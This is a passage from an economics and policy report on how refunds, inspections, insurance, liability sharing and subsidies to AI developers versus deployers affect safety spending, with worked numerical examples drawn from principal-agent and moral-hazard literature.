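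Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding the visible part of a job can make the whole job worse. Workers divide their attention among several tasks, so a bonus for one draws effort away from the others if the tasks compete for the same time. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to bonuses.

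In one version of their model, a worker willingly does a fair amount of work without a bonus, but the work is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no attention. The best bonus for the measured task is then zero, even if the worker does not mind risk. This result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's attention. If good records help engineers judge an AI model, paying for records could also improve their judgement.

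The worked example from the previous section can show how much this matters. Without a refund, the firm spends $10.99 million on controls. Suppose these controls are hard to verify, so the payer instead offers a 50% refund on a verifiable control that does the same job but is only 60% as effective. After the refund, the firm pays 50 cents for protection that would otherwise cost it 60 cents, so it switches entirely. Its chance of an accident becomes 0.10·e^(−0.06x), and it adds controls until

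1.8·e^(−0.06x) = 0.5,

which gives x = $21.35 million.

| Refund | Firm's spending ($ million) | Effective spending ($ million) | Chance of an accident | Refund paid ($ million) | Spending plus expected harm to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.99 | 10.99 | 3.3% | 0 | 44.3 |
| 50% on the original controls | 17.92 | 17.92 | 1.7% | 9.0 | 34.6 |
| 50% on the verifiable control only | 21.35 | 12.81 | 2.8% | 10.67 | 49.1 |

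Effective spending, measured in dollars of the original controls, rises only from $10.99 million to $12.81 million. Actual spending almost doubles to $21.35 million, and the payer funds $10.67 million of it. Accidents become rarer, but the extra $10.4 million prevents only $5.6 million of expected harm, so society would be better off without the refund. A payer that looked only at reported spending, or only at the accident rate, would think the scheme had worked.

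The firm switches whenever the verifiable control's effectiveness, relative to the unverifiable one, exceeds 1 − s, where s is the refund rate. A 50% refund therefore makes it switch to any verifiable control that is more than half as effective, while ARI's 25% rate would make it switch only if the control were more than 75% as effective. In the example, a 50% refund leaves society worse off if the verifiable control is between 50% and about 70% as effective, and better off above that. For the control that is 60% as effective, no refund rate does better than no refund. These results hold only if the two controls are substitutes. A firm would keep both if the audit caught problems that its engineers missed.

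Raising φ avoids this distortion because a firm that bears more of the harm has a stronger reason to use every control that works, including those an outsider cannot see. Raising φ therefore has an advantage over a refund when some controls are hard to verify, as long as the firm can pay for the damage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider how to divide work between people. A payer could fund an outside team that does only verifiable tests, so the reward would not divert the attention of the developer's own engineers. But the developer might respond by doing less testing itself.

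### Relabelling

*Relabelling* means reporting ordinary spending as safety spending to claim reimbursement. The firm moves existing spending to another heading, whereas padding wastes money on things it would not otherwise buy. Bougheas and Worrall describe a related case in which the US government recovered $200 million from the defence contractor Sundstrand in 1989, after a court found that the company had mixed its commercial costs with its government costs.

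Developers can easily relabel product work as safety work because much safety work also improves the product. Training a chatbot to stop inventing facts reduces the chance that someone acts on a false answer, but customers also want accurate answers and will pay for them. A developer could claim the whole cost of such training as safety spending without making a false statement. ARI's broad definition of safety research would allow many such claims.

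A refund may also draw developers towards the safety projects with the most commercial value. With a 25% refund, a developer breaks even on a project that returns 75 cents for each dollar spent, counting both extra sales and avoided losses. The developer would make money on a project that returned 80 cents in extra sales and prevented no accidents, provided it qualified as safety work, but would lose money on one that prevented $5 of harm to outsiders and returned only 50 cents.

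If the refund has no ceiling, relabelling wastes the payer's money but does not reduce safety. Suppose the firm in the worked example gets a 50% refund and relabels $10 million of product work as safety work. The next dollar of real controls still costs it 50 cents, so it still spends $17.92 million on them. The payer's bill rises from $9 million to $14 million for the same $6.9 million of additional safety spending.

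When refunds have a ceiling, relabelling can remove the incentive to spend more on controls. Suppose the payer refunds half of the first $15 million. An honest firm raises its spending on controls from $10.99 million to $15 million. A firm that relabels $10 million of product work as controls reaches the ceiling with only $5 million of real controls, and any further spending earns no refund. It collects the maximum refund of $7.5 million but spends $10.99 million on controls, the same as without the scheme.

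Relabelling can also inflate refunds that cover only spending above a floor, the design that looked like a bargain in the previous section. If the floor is last year's reported safety spending and the firm did not count its product work then, every dollar of product work it now relabels as safety looks like new spending. ARI's credit depends on a year-on-year increase, so it could reward a change in bookkeeping.

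A moving floor also discourages real increases in safety spending. Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended their analysis to relationships that last several years. A firm that reveals it can work cheaply may face tougher terms later, so it has a reason to hide its efficiency, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Similarly, under a credit with a moving floor, a developer that doubles its safety spending this year raises the amount it must beat next year. It may prefer to spread the increase over several years, even if the work is urgent.

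A firm has less reason to relabel other spending as safety work when the refund is low or the disguise is expensive. In Bougheas and Worrall's model, a firm can also pad its costs purely through accounting, at some cost to itself. If the payer refunds a share s, the firm keeps relabelling until disguising another dollar costs it s dollars. The payer can limit relabelling by requiring separate accounts for safety work, which make the disguise more expensive, but honest firms would also have to pay to keep them.

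### What inspections can fix

Payers can also send inspectors. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, model a principal that pays a firm a share of the value its work produces. The firm chooses how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety step. Skipping the step may lead to a disaster, and if it does, the principal pays the firm nothing. The principal can pay to inspect at random. An inspection shows with certainty whether the firm took the step, and a firm that skipped it loses its pay.

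Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 million, the safety step costs $2 million, and skipping it leads to a disaster 1% of the time. Without inspections, the developer can expect $9.9 million if it skips the step and $8 million if it doesn't, so it skips. If the developer's other work stays the same, the principal must inspect at least 19% of the time to get it to take the step. If the developer expected to earn $20 million, inspecting about 9% of the time would be enough, because it would have more to lose.

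Fallah and Jordan prove that when disasters are rare enough, no contract of this kind secures the safety step without inspections. In the example, pay alone could secure it only if the developer's work were worth at least $200 million to the principal. Bonuses and reputation are therefore unreliable ways to prevent rare accidents, because a firm that cuts corners will usually not have one.

Their main result on balancing pay and inspections is that the principal should inspect less and pay more when inspections become more expensive. It should also pay more when the safety step becomes more expensive, but the best inspection rate may then rise or fall, because higher pay gives the firm more to lose. When many firms differ only in how costly they are to inspect, the principal may leave a large share of the costlier ones uninspected and pay them more instead, so a developer could profit from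 being hard to inspect.

The model makes inspection look easier than it would be for AI. In the model, the safety step is either taken or not, and inspectors never make mistakes. Real inspectors might be able to check whether an AI developer ran a required test or kept its model weights in a secure system, but not whether its staff thought carefully about the results. Inspecting only the controls that can be verified could even pull more effort away from those that can't, just as a refund can. Disasters in the model are also infinitely bad for the principal, so the model cannot help a government decide how much a safety measure is worth.

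Inspections can deter false claims if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a developer gets a 25-cent refund for each dollar it relabels as safety spending, and must repay the refund plus a fine of the same size if an audit catches it. Relabelling then stops being profitable only if the tax authority audits at least half of all claims. If the fine were four times the refund, auditing one claim in five would be enough. But a court is unlikely to impose such a fine on a developer whose work really served both safety and sales.

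### A principal-agent model for AI

In *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, Yoo and Giannetti apply the principal-agent model to AI. A user pays a developer, who can build a system with high or low "ethical alignment". High alignment takes more effort but brings the user greater benefits on average. The user sees the benefits but may not see the effort.

If the developer does not mind risk, hidden effort makes no difference to the outcome. The contract gives the developer the whole benefit from the system, minus a fixed sum that goes to the user. Suppose high alignment raises the expected benefit from $7 million to $10 million and costs the developer an extra $2 million. The developer keeps the additional $3 million, so it chooses high alignment without supervision. It bears all the consequences of its decision, as a firm does when φ = 1 in the refund model. A developer that dislikes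 risk would want compensation for an uncertain income, and hidden effort would then make the contract less efficient.

Yoo and Giannetti acknowledge that they assume fully rational developers and ignore social pressure, and they suggest that future models include several principals. More important for safety spending, the benefits in their contract go to the user, so if an accident hurts outsiders, the contract can be ideal for both parties and still produce too little safety. The model also gives the developer only one kind of effort to choose, which rules out neglecting careful judgement in favour of documentation. Because the user's fixed sum is due whatever happens, the developer must be able to absorb the loss when the system fails, which a small company could not do after a serious accident.

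## What happens when the payer covers losses instead of controls?

Insurance usually weakens a firm's reason to prevent accidents, because the firm saves less when it prevents one. In the simple model, covering half the firm's losses exactly cancels the effect of refunding half the cost of its controls. An insurer can offset this by charging less to firms with good controls, but that only returns spending on controls to its uninsured level. Insurance can raise spending above that level when it covers damages that the firm would owe but could not pay.

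### Adding insurance to the model

An insurer agrees to pay a fraction k of the firm's own accident losses. This fraction is the *loss cover*. An accident then costs the firm φ(1 − k)H instead of φH, and its expected bill is

(1 − s)x + p(x)φ(1 − k)H + premium.

If the premium is the same whatever the firm spends on controls, it doesn't affect the firm's choice. The firm adds controls until

−p′(x)φ(1 − k)H = 1 − s.

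In the worked example, an accident does $1,000 million of harm and the firm bears $300 million of it, so the rule gives x = 10·ln(3(1 − k)/(1 − s)).

| Arrangement | Firm's spending ($ million) | Chance of an accident | Spending plus expected harm to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, no refund | 10.99 | 3.3% | 44.3 |
| 50% cover, fixed premium | 4.05 | 6.7% | 70.7 |
| 50% cover, fixed premium, 50% refund | 10.99 | 3.3% | 44.3 |
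| 50% cover, premium reflects controls | 10.99 | 3.3% | 44.3 |
| 50% cover, fixed premium, 85% refund (efficient) | 23.03 | 1.0% | 33.0 |

If an insurer covers half of a firm's losses for a fixed premium, the chance of an accident doubles. If it covers two thirds or more, the firm buys no controls.

A 50% refund brings the firm's spending on controls back to $10.99 million. The firm then pays half the cost of each control and keeps half of what the control saves, so it makes the same choice as a firm with neither insurance nor refund. The government pays out $5.5 million, and accidents are as likely as they would be with neither. Spending reaches the efficient level only if the refund equals 1 − φ(1 − k), which is 85% here. If the government had set the refund at 70%, the right rate for an uninsured firm, and the firm then bought 50% cover, spending would fall from $23.0 million to $16.1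 million.

The firm pays for its reduced care through a higher premium. An insurer that expects it to spend only $4.05 million on controls must charge $10 million to cover the average payout. If the firm could commit to spending $10.99 million, a premium of $5 million would be enough. The insured firm pays an average of $24.1 million for controls, the premium and the losses it still bears, compared with $21.0 million without insurance. It would buy this cover only if it disliked risk enough to accept the higher average cost, or if a customer or the law required it.

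Steven Shavell analysed two partial remedies for moral hazard in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979). The insurer can observe the firm's care and base its terms on it, or leave the firm with part of the loss.

If the insurer sees every control and charges exactly its expected payout, the premium is p(x)φkH. Adding the losses the firm still bears, p(x)φ(1 − k)H, gives p(x)φH. This total doesn't depend on k, the share of losses insured, so the firm again spends $10.99 million. That is less than half the efficient $23.03 million, because $700 million of the harm never becomes a claim against the firm and so affects neither the premium nor the losses the firm bears.

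There is some evidence that monitoring by insurers changes behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a US study of drivers who accepted closer monitoring by their car insurer in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer under monitoring. But an insurer can measure how someone drives much more easily than how carefully a developer reads its test results.

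An insurer that gives discounts only for verifiable controls creates the same distortion as a refund that covers only those controls. In the earlier example, the verifiable control is 60% as effective per dollar as the controls that outsiders cannot check. With 50% cover, the firm keeps only half of what the unverifiable controls save, but the premium discount lets it keep all of what the verifiable one saves. It therefore spends $9.8 million on the verifiable control and nothing on the others. That is close to the uninsured firm's $10.99 million, but it protects only as well as $5.9 million spent on the unverifiable controls, and the chance of an accident is 5.6%.

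### Leaving part of the loss with the firm

Insurers have three common ways to leave some of the loss with the customer. With a *deductible*, the customer pays the first part of any loss. With *coinsurance*, the customer pays a set percentage of the loss. A *limit* caps what the insurer pays, so the customer bears anything above it.

In the worked example, a $150 million deductible, 50% coinsurance and a $150 million limit each leave the firm with half of its $300 million loss, so it spends $4.05 million on safety under each. The incentives differ when the firm can reduce the loss from an accident. Suppose it could cut the loss from $300 million to $200 million by shutting down a faulty system early. With the deductible, it would save nothing, because it pays $150 million either way. It would save $50 million with coinsurance and $100 million with the limit.

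A small deductible has no effect in this example because the firm buys controls only if it has more than $100 million of its own at stake. With a $20 million deductible, it would still spend nothing on controls. Trout is more hopeful about small deductibles because people do not always respond in proportion to costs. He cites an experiment on health insurance, which is weak evidence about how a large AI developer would behave.

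### When the firm cannot pay

A firm is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay the full damages it may owe. Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm with $300 million in assets that causes $1 billion of harm can lose only $300 million, even if a court holds it liable for the full amount. It bears a share φ = 0.3 of the loss, so it behaves like the firm in the worked example and spends $10.99 million. The victims bear the other $700 million, so bankruptcy works like free insurance for the firm.

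Limited assets do less harm than this suggests, for two reasons. First, victims cannot collect money spent on controls, which makes controls cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. Trout notes that this matters little when accidents are rare, and in the worked example it changes spending by less than $0.1 million. Second, the economists Evans and Gilpatric point out that a bankrupt firm also loses its future profits. If those were worth $400 million, the firm would have $700 million at stake and would spend $19.5 million on controls. But a firm already struggling to make a profit may cut safety spending to stay in business.

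Insurance can help a judgment-proof firm take more care. Suppose the law requires the firm to insure the $700 million it could not pay, and the premium reflects its controls. The firm then pays for the whole expected harm, partly through its own losses and partly through the premium, so it spends the efficient $23.03 million on controls. If the insurer cannot see the controls, the firm still has its own $300 million at stake and spends $10.99 million, as before. Insuring the whole $1 billion also leads to efficient spending if the insurer can see the controls, but if it can't, the firm spends nothing. An insurance requirement should therefore start where the firm's own money runs out, unless the insurer can observe controls well.

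This works only if the firm would legally owe the rest of the damages. If the firm pays for only 30% of the harm because victims cannot prove that the AI caused the rest, the insurer has no reason to charge for the other 70%.

A judgment-proof firm would not buy such cover voluntarily. Its average yearly bill would rise from $21.0 million to $33.0 million, mostly to protect other people. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms with few assets take less care, and Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling, in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. The law could instead require firms to hold enough assets to pay. Trout finds that, in theory, asset requirements are better when firms mainly control how likely an accident is, and insurance is better when they mainly control how bad it is.

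Whether leading AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout considers a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it and that several startups probably could not, but concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. His figures for the startups are out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which he put at about $2 billion, has since grown several times over, so his conclusion has probably become stronger for accidents of this size.

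Far larger disasters are possible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares them with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A developer that could pay $100 billion would bear only a tenth of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster, and commercial insurance could not cover the rest.

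### Liability caps and expected bailouts

A legal cap on damages also covers part of the firm's losses, but the firm pays no premium for it. If a cap cut liability in the worked example from $300 million to $200 million, the firm would spend $6.9 million on controls and the chance of an accident would rise to 5%. With a cap of $100 million, the firm would spend nothing on controls.

A firm may also expect the government to rescue it. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government would pay its losses, it spends the same $4.05 million as a firm with 50% cover. The rescue might consist of cheap loans, government contracts or emergency services that the firm never pays for. Relief for victims weakens the firm's incentives only if it reduces what the firm has to pay them.

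Trout thinks AI developers could come to expect such help because US governments of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to the economy and national security. But a disaster might lead to harsh regulation, which would make a rescue less likely. He also found little sign that the government absorbed the responsible companies' costs after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill.

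A government that expects to cover losses anyway could charge for that protection in advance, though few do it well. The US terrorism insurance programme charges insurers essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than similar programmes in other countries did. He also credits it with drawing private insurers into the market, because they would not have covered the first layer of losses without a government promise to cover the largest ones.

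### When could insurance make AI safer?

Trout argues that insurance lowers harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. How much insurance can lower harm depends on how far firms were from the efficient level of care before they bought it. If they were already taking efficient care, an insurer could only make things worse or leave them unchanged.

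He sees the most potential in rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers already push developers to fix everyday faults such as invented facts, but give them much less reason to study unlikely disasters. Competition and overconfident founders make this neglect worse. Safety research also has high upfront costs, and rivals can copy the results.

An insurer with several clients can solve part of this research problem. Suppose five firms like the one in the worked example each have 50% cover at a fixed premium, and the insurer can fund research that protects each firm as effectively as its own controls would. An insurer with only one of these clients would gain nothing by paying for research, because the client would cut its own spending in response. An insurer with all five has $750 million at stake and would spend about $20 million. The clients would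 stop buying their own controls, but each one's chance of an accident would still be 1.3%, down from 3.3% without insurance. It is optimistic to assume that one research programme could protect five different developers equally well.

US car insurers have done something like this. They jointly fund a research institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash, but Trout calls such cooperation the exception. He expects insurers to work hardest at preventing losses when these conditions hold:

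- The customers are large companies, so the savings justify the cost of inspecting them.
- The possible payouts are so large that the insurer cannot afford to learn from a series of accidents.
- The law makes it clear who must pay, and preferably does not require victims to prove carelessness. Otherwise the insurer may find it cheaper to help its client avoid lawsuits than to prevent harm.
- The insurer specialises in the risk, or is a *mutual*, which its own policyholders own.

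Trout's evidence for mutuals comes mainly from US nuclear power. Plant operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurance pool when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The industry then set up its own inspection body, which became closely linked to a mutual insurer. Operators must now belong to the inspection body to buy the mutual's insurance, and the body's inspections affect their premiums. Trout describes this as unusually effective self-regulation, but federal regulators could also revoke a plant's licence, so the mutual does not fully explain that effectiveness.

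For AI, Trout wants a law that requires the largest developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He wants it to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and to ban *pure captives*, insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A captive leaves the loss with its owner and provides no outside check. He opposes a broad requirement that also covers routine accidents, where he sees little evidence that the market has failed.

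One objection is that nobody can price disasters that have never happened. Trout infers from cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism insurance that insurers can usually price known dangers but struggle with unforeseen ones, though he doubts that any other institution does better. He also considers the insurance lobby's influence and the danger that compulsory insurance would crowd out direct regulation. That would be a serious loss, because a regulator can require controls against harm that never becomes a claim, while an insurer has no reason to. The limit on commercial cover is also a problem, since an insurer that has sold a $20 billion policy has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $200 billion.

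Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund this research. A legal requirement to buy insurance could benefit companies like his. But such startups currently cover small and medium accidents, the part of the market where he finds intervention hard to justify. His framework is qualitative, so it cannot predict whether a particular policy would do more good than harm.

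### Pricing an AI agent from its logs

AI agents, which act on their own in other software, leave logs that an insurer could use to check how they behave. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose setting premiums from these logs. Fixed rules sort each action into classes such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. Each action gets a risk score based on how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly the log could tie a loss to it. The rules multiply this score by a measure of how hard the action is to undo, so reading a file scores zero. They then combine the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim.

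In one of their examples, an agent repairs some code and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. The method puts the chance of failure at 22.1% and the amount at stake at $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. The premium also includes a charge for the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is $18,327:

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324.

That is 42% of the amount at stake. Under the default assumptions, having an engineer review a coding task costs $80, so checking the database change first would be far cheaper than insuring it. The method would raise an alert before the change.

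Xu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated customers. Charging everyone who used the same product the same price produced an average pricing error of $17,700, and basing premiums on logs cut it to $569. But the simulation generated the log scores from each task's true risk, so the logs were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the scores were only moderately better than chance at predicting which tasks would fail (0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

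The paper also applies the method to 1,000 real coding logs, with dollar losses estimated from scenarios. Reviewing the riskiest 18.8% of tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Accurate premiums alone did not reduce these losses, but the logs were already fixed, so no developer or customer could respond to a higher premium by taking more care. The result supports reviewing risky actions before they happen, but it doesn't test whether pricing improves behaviour.

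The same problem affects their estimate that 20% coinsurance would reduce the cost of claims by 20%. That is the reduction you would get if the customer paid a fifth of each claim and nobody changed their behaviour.

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, because an insurer cannot compare the logs of an agent that might do anything. Even with these limits, a faulty model update could cause losses for many customers at once. In their simulations, premiums with the heaviest charge for extreme losses covered the insurer's costs in only 79.8% of cases.

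They also assert in an appendix, without testing it, that a developer with no remaining liability will spend too little on safety. This follows from the rule above, because with full cover (k = 1) and a fixed premium, preventing an accident saves the firm nothing.

### Making AI developers responsible for each other

Friedman proposes that if a leading AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other leading developers should be required to pay the rest. He calls this *shared residual liability* and bases it on the associations through which US insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer.

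Suppose five developers each have $300 million, and one causes the $1 billion accident in the worked example. That developer pays $300 million, and the other four pay $175 million each. The scheme doesn't change its own incentive to take care, because it still stands to lose everything it has. Friedman compares this to a deductible equal to the firm's whole ability to pay.

Friedman also considers making the others pay sooner, because a developer's bankruptcy might disrupt safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology. This would bring back moral hazard. If the others began paying once the responsible firm had paid $150 million, that firm would again spend only $4.05 million on controls. He suggests that the firm could repay the others over time, which would restore its incentive to the extent that it actually repaid them.

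Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A developer could then lower its share by staying small, but better controls would not reduce its share unless the formula also measured them. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts holding the responsible developer liable.

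The scheme's main attraction is that it would give developers a reason to watch each other. They understand the technology better than regulators do, and could agree on safety standards, pay for outside audits or share tools that make models safer. Friedman would exempt such agreements from competition law if necessary. He adds that if the scheme made some developers more reckless, the others would have more reason to restrain them.

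Trout doubts that this incentive would be enough, because each developer would prefer to let the others do the monitoring. In the worked example, when the risky firm spends $10.99 million on controls, another dollar would save the other four firms $2.33 in total but only 58 cents each. They would gain by paying for more controls together, but none would do it alone.

Nuclear power is one test of this objection. In 1975 Congress made US plant operators share the cost of any accident too large for ordinary insurance, but they owed payment only after such an accident. Trout notes that the operators formed a mutual and policed each other effectively only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. He therefore proposes that AI developers pay into a mutual from the start and vote on how it is run.

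## Does it matter whether the developer or the deployer is reimbursed?

In the examples so far, one firm bought all the controls. In practice, two firms often share the work. For example, OpenAI trained the model behind Scout, and Duke tested and adapted it. A payer that reimburses one of them has to consider how the other will respond.

In Tsoy's model of a developer and its competing deployers, a subsidy to deployers raises safety as long as they still do safety work themselves. A subsidy to the developer mostly replaces the deployers' safety work, and raises safety only once the deployers have stopped doing any. Results differ in other models, mainly because their assumptions differ about when the firms agree on a price and what the firms can observe.

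### How the two firms divide the work

In Tsoy's model, the developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for using its AI model. Each deployer then decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the deployers compete for customers. Errors cost the deployers money through fines and lost reputation, but cost the developer nothing directly. The developer gains from safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer AI model.

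The developer and the deployer both measure their safety work in units of training data. If the developer supplies n units (counting the model's basic safety as the first) and a deployer adds k units, the deployer's total safety is k + n^ρ. In this section, k means safety work, not loss cover. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how well the developer's general-purpose data carry over to the deployer's task.

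A deployer loses Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β in profit because of errors and pays λk for its own safety work, where:

- b is the cost that errors add to each unit of the deployer's output when total safety is 1.
- A is the profit the deployer loses for each dollar added to that unit cost.
- β describes how quickly errors become rarer as total safety rises.
- λ is the price of one unit of the deployer's safety work.

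The deployer adds work until another unit would save it exactly λ. This happens when its total safety reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

so its own contribution is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

Each deployer has a safety target, k_m, and makes up whatever the developer's contribution, n^ρ, doesn't cover. Each one-unit rise in that contribution reduces the deployer's own work by one unit, until the deployer does none.

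Suppose β = 1, a unit of safety work costs a deployer $100,000, and bA is $10 million. Then bA/λ = 100 and the target is √100 = 10 units. With 10 units, errors cost the deployer $1 million a year. An eleventh unit would save it about $91,000, less than the $100,000 it would cost.

### Why the developer may do too little

The developer's work helps every deployer, so it can be far cheaper than having each of them do the same work separately. But the developer pays for this work before it negotiates its fees, so each deployer keeps part of the benefit. If the developer's bargaining power gives it a share g of the gains (Tsoy writes φ, which this report already uses for the borne share of harm), it does only as much work as that share repays.

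Suppose there are 16 deployers, g and ρ are both one half, and a unit costs the developer $100,000 too. When deployers pay by subscription and still do some safety work themselves, the developer's contribution to each one's safety is

n^ρ = 16 × g × ρ = 4.

Each deployer adds 6 to reach its target of 10. The firms' combined earnings would be highest if the developer contributed 8, the result of the same formula with g = 1. The developer would spend $4.8 million more and the deployers would save $6.4 million. The deployers would be willing to pay for this increase together, but each one bargains alone.

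In this example, the deployers make up for the developer's under-investment, so safety stays the same but costs more. The developer's under-investment lowers safety only when the deployers have stopped doing their own safety work.

The type of fee also affects how much safety work the developer does. A per-use fee raises a deployer's cost of serving another customer, so paying the developer a dollar this way reduces the deployer's profit by more than a dollar. If the 16 deployers' products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a per-use fee lowers the developer's effective share of the gains from 50% to about 40%, and the developer does less safety work than under a subscription.

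### What each subsidy buys

A 36% subsidy to the deployers cuts their price from $100,000 to $64,000 a unit. Their target rises from 10 to √(100/0.64) = 12.5, so total safety rises by 25%. The same subsidy to the developer leaves total safety at 10.

To compare the costs, suppose the deployers bear 64% of the harm from errors and other people bear the rest. Under the refund rule s = 1 − φ, the refund would then be 36%. The table does not account for price changes or customers who switch between deployers.

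| Arrangement | Developer's contribution | Each deployer's own work | Total safety | Cost of all safety work ($ million) | Subsidy paid ($ million) | Safety work plus harm to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 4 | 6 | 10 | 11.1 | 0 | 36.1 |
| 36% to deployers | 2.56 | 9.94 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 5.7 | 36.5 |
| 36% to the developer | 6.25 | 3.75 | 10 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 34.8 |
| 50% to the developer | 8 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 34.5 |
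| 36% to deployers and 68% to the developer | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 6.9 | 33.5 |
| No subsidy, but deployers bear all the harm | 4 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 0 | 35.1 |

The subsidy to deployers raises safety but leaves society slightly worse off. It makes safety work cheaper for deployers, so they have less reason to pay the developer for it, and the developer cuts its spending from $1.5 million to about $0.6 million. The deployers replace work that protected all 16 of them with work that protects only one deployer each time it is done.

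Unlike a subsidy to the deployer, a subsidy to the developer does not improve safety until it exceeds 60%, but it does move work to the firm that can do it most cheaply. A 50% subsidy leads the firms to the arrangement they would have chosen together. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of such a subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit.

Reimbursing both gives the best result. The deployers need 36% reimbursement because other people bear 36% of the harm. Their subsidy reduces what the developer's work saves them to 64% of its real value, and the developer receives only half of that, or 32%, so the payer must cover the remaining 68% for the developer. A government would need to know the developer's bargaining power to calculate the developer's rate, and that is probably harder to estimate than the cost of a control.

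Making deployers bear all the harm also raises total safety to 12.5, but the developer doesn't cut back on safety. Higher fines leave the price of the deployers' own safety work unchanged, so the developer's work still saves deployers just as much. The fines also need no public money, but they lower profits, which Tsoy warns might slow the adoption of AI.

### When deployers have stopped doing their own safety work

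If the developer can produce safety data for $20,000 a unit instead of $100,000, it contributes 12.6 to each deployer's safety. That exceeds the deployers' target of 10, so they do nothing themselves.

A 36% subsidy to the deployers has no effect, because it raises their target only to 12.5. The same subsidy to the developer raises total safety to 14.6 and costs $1.5 million. A 50% subsidy to the deployers gets them to contribute again, but the developer cuts its contribution to 10. Total safety then reaches only 14.1, and the subsidy costs $3.3 million.

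Deployers differ in how much safety work they do, and many US hospitals in the national sample cited earlier apparently did not monitor their AI. Tsoy's formula also works for deployers with different safety targets. Suppose one hospital has a target of 10 and another has a target of 3, and a subsidy leads the developer to raise its contribution from 4 to 6.25. The first hospital cuts its own work by the same amount, so its total safety stays at 10. The second was doing no work because the developer's contribution already exceeded its target, so its total rises from 4 to 6.25. A subsidy to the developer can therefore protect patients at the least careful hospitals even if it displaces safety work at others.

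### How far to trust these results

Tsoy's conclusions come from algebra, and nobody has tested them on data from AI firms. The model treats a subsidy as a lower price for safety work, so it leaves out the possibility that firms pad their costs or relabel other spending as safety work. It also assumes that regulators enforce safety rules perfectly, with fines large enough to make every firm comply. It includes only one developer, so it cannot capture a race to release first.

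The model covers only everyday errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, that become rarer with more training data. It also assumes that AI lowers deployers' costs only modestly, so that no deployer can use it to drive the others out of business.

Deployers in the model also do safety work partly to win customers from each other. With 16 deployers selling fairly close substitutes, a deployer that lowers its own error costs gains six times as much profit as the industry gains overall, because most of its gain is profit taken from rivals. A subsidy to deployers could therefore fund more of this competition for customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much deployers' errors harm other people.

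Even then, counting harm to consumers does not always strengthen the case for more safety work. Tsoy points out that when AI becomes cheaper and safer, deployers sell more of it, which also leads to more of the errors that training cannot remove.

For subsidies, probably the most important assumption is that the developer's safety work can replace the deployer's. OpenAI might not have found the dosing errors that Duke's clinicians caught, however much general safety training it did. If the developer's and deployer's controls catch different faults, a subsidy to the developer will displace less of the deployer's work and raise total safety more.

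### How a weak safety standard can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that requiring a minimum level of safety from the deployer alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer cuts back on safety by more than the deployer adds.

In one model, the developer and one deployer first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then invests in safety, and the deployer adds to it. In the simplest example, each unit of final safety brings in $1, and each party's cost in dollars is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue evenly, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each receives 25 cents and spends 6.25 cents, which leaves each with 18.75 cents.

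Suppose a regulator requires the deployer to deliver safety of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. If the developer does nothing, the deployer must bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. The developer then receives 24.5 cents without spending anything, which is better than 18.75 cents. The deployer makes about half a cent, just enough to stay in business, and safety falls to 0.49.

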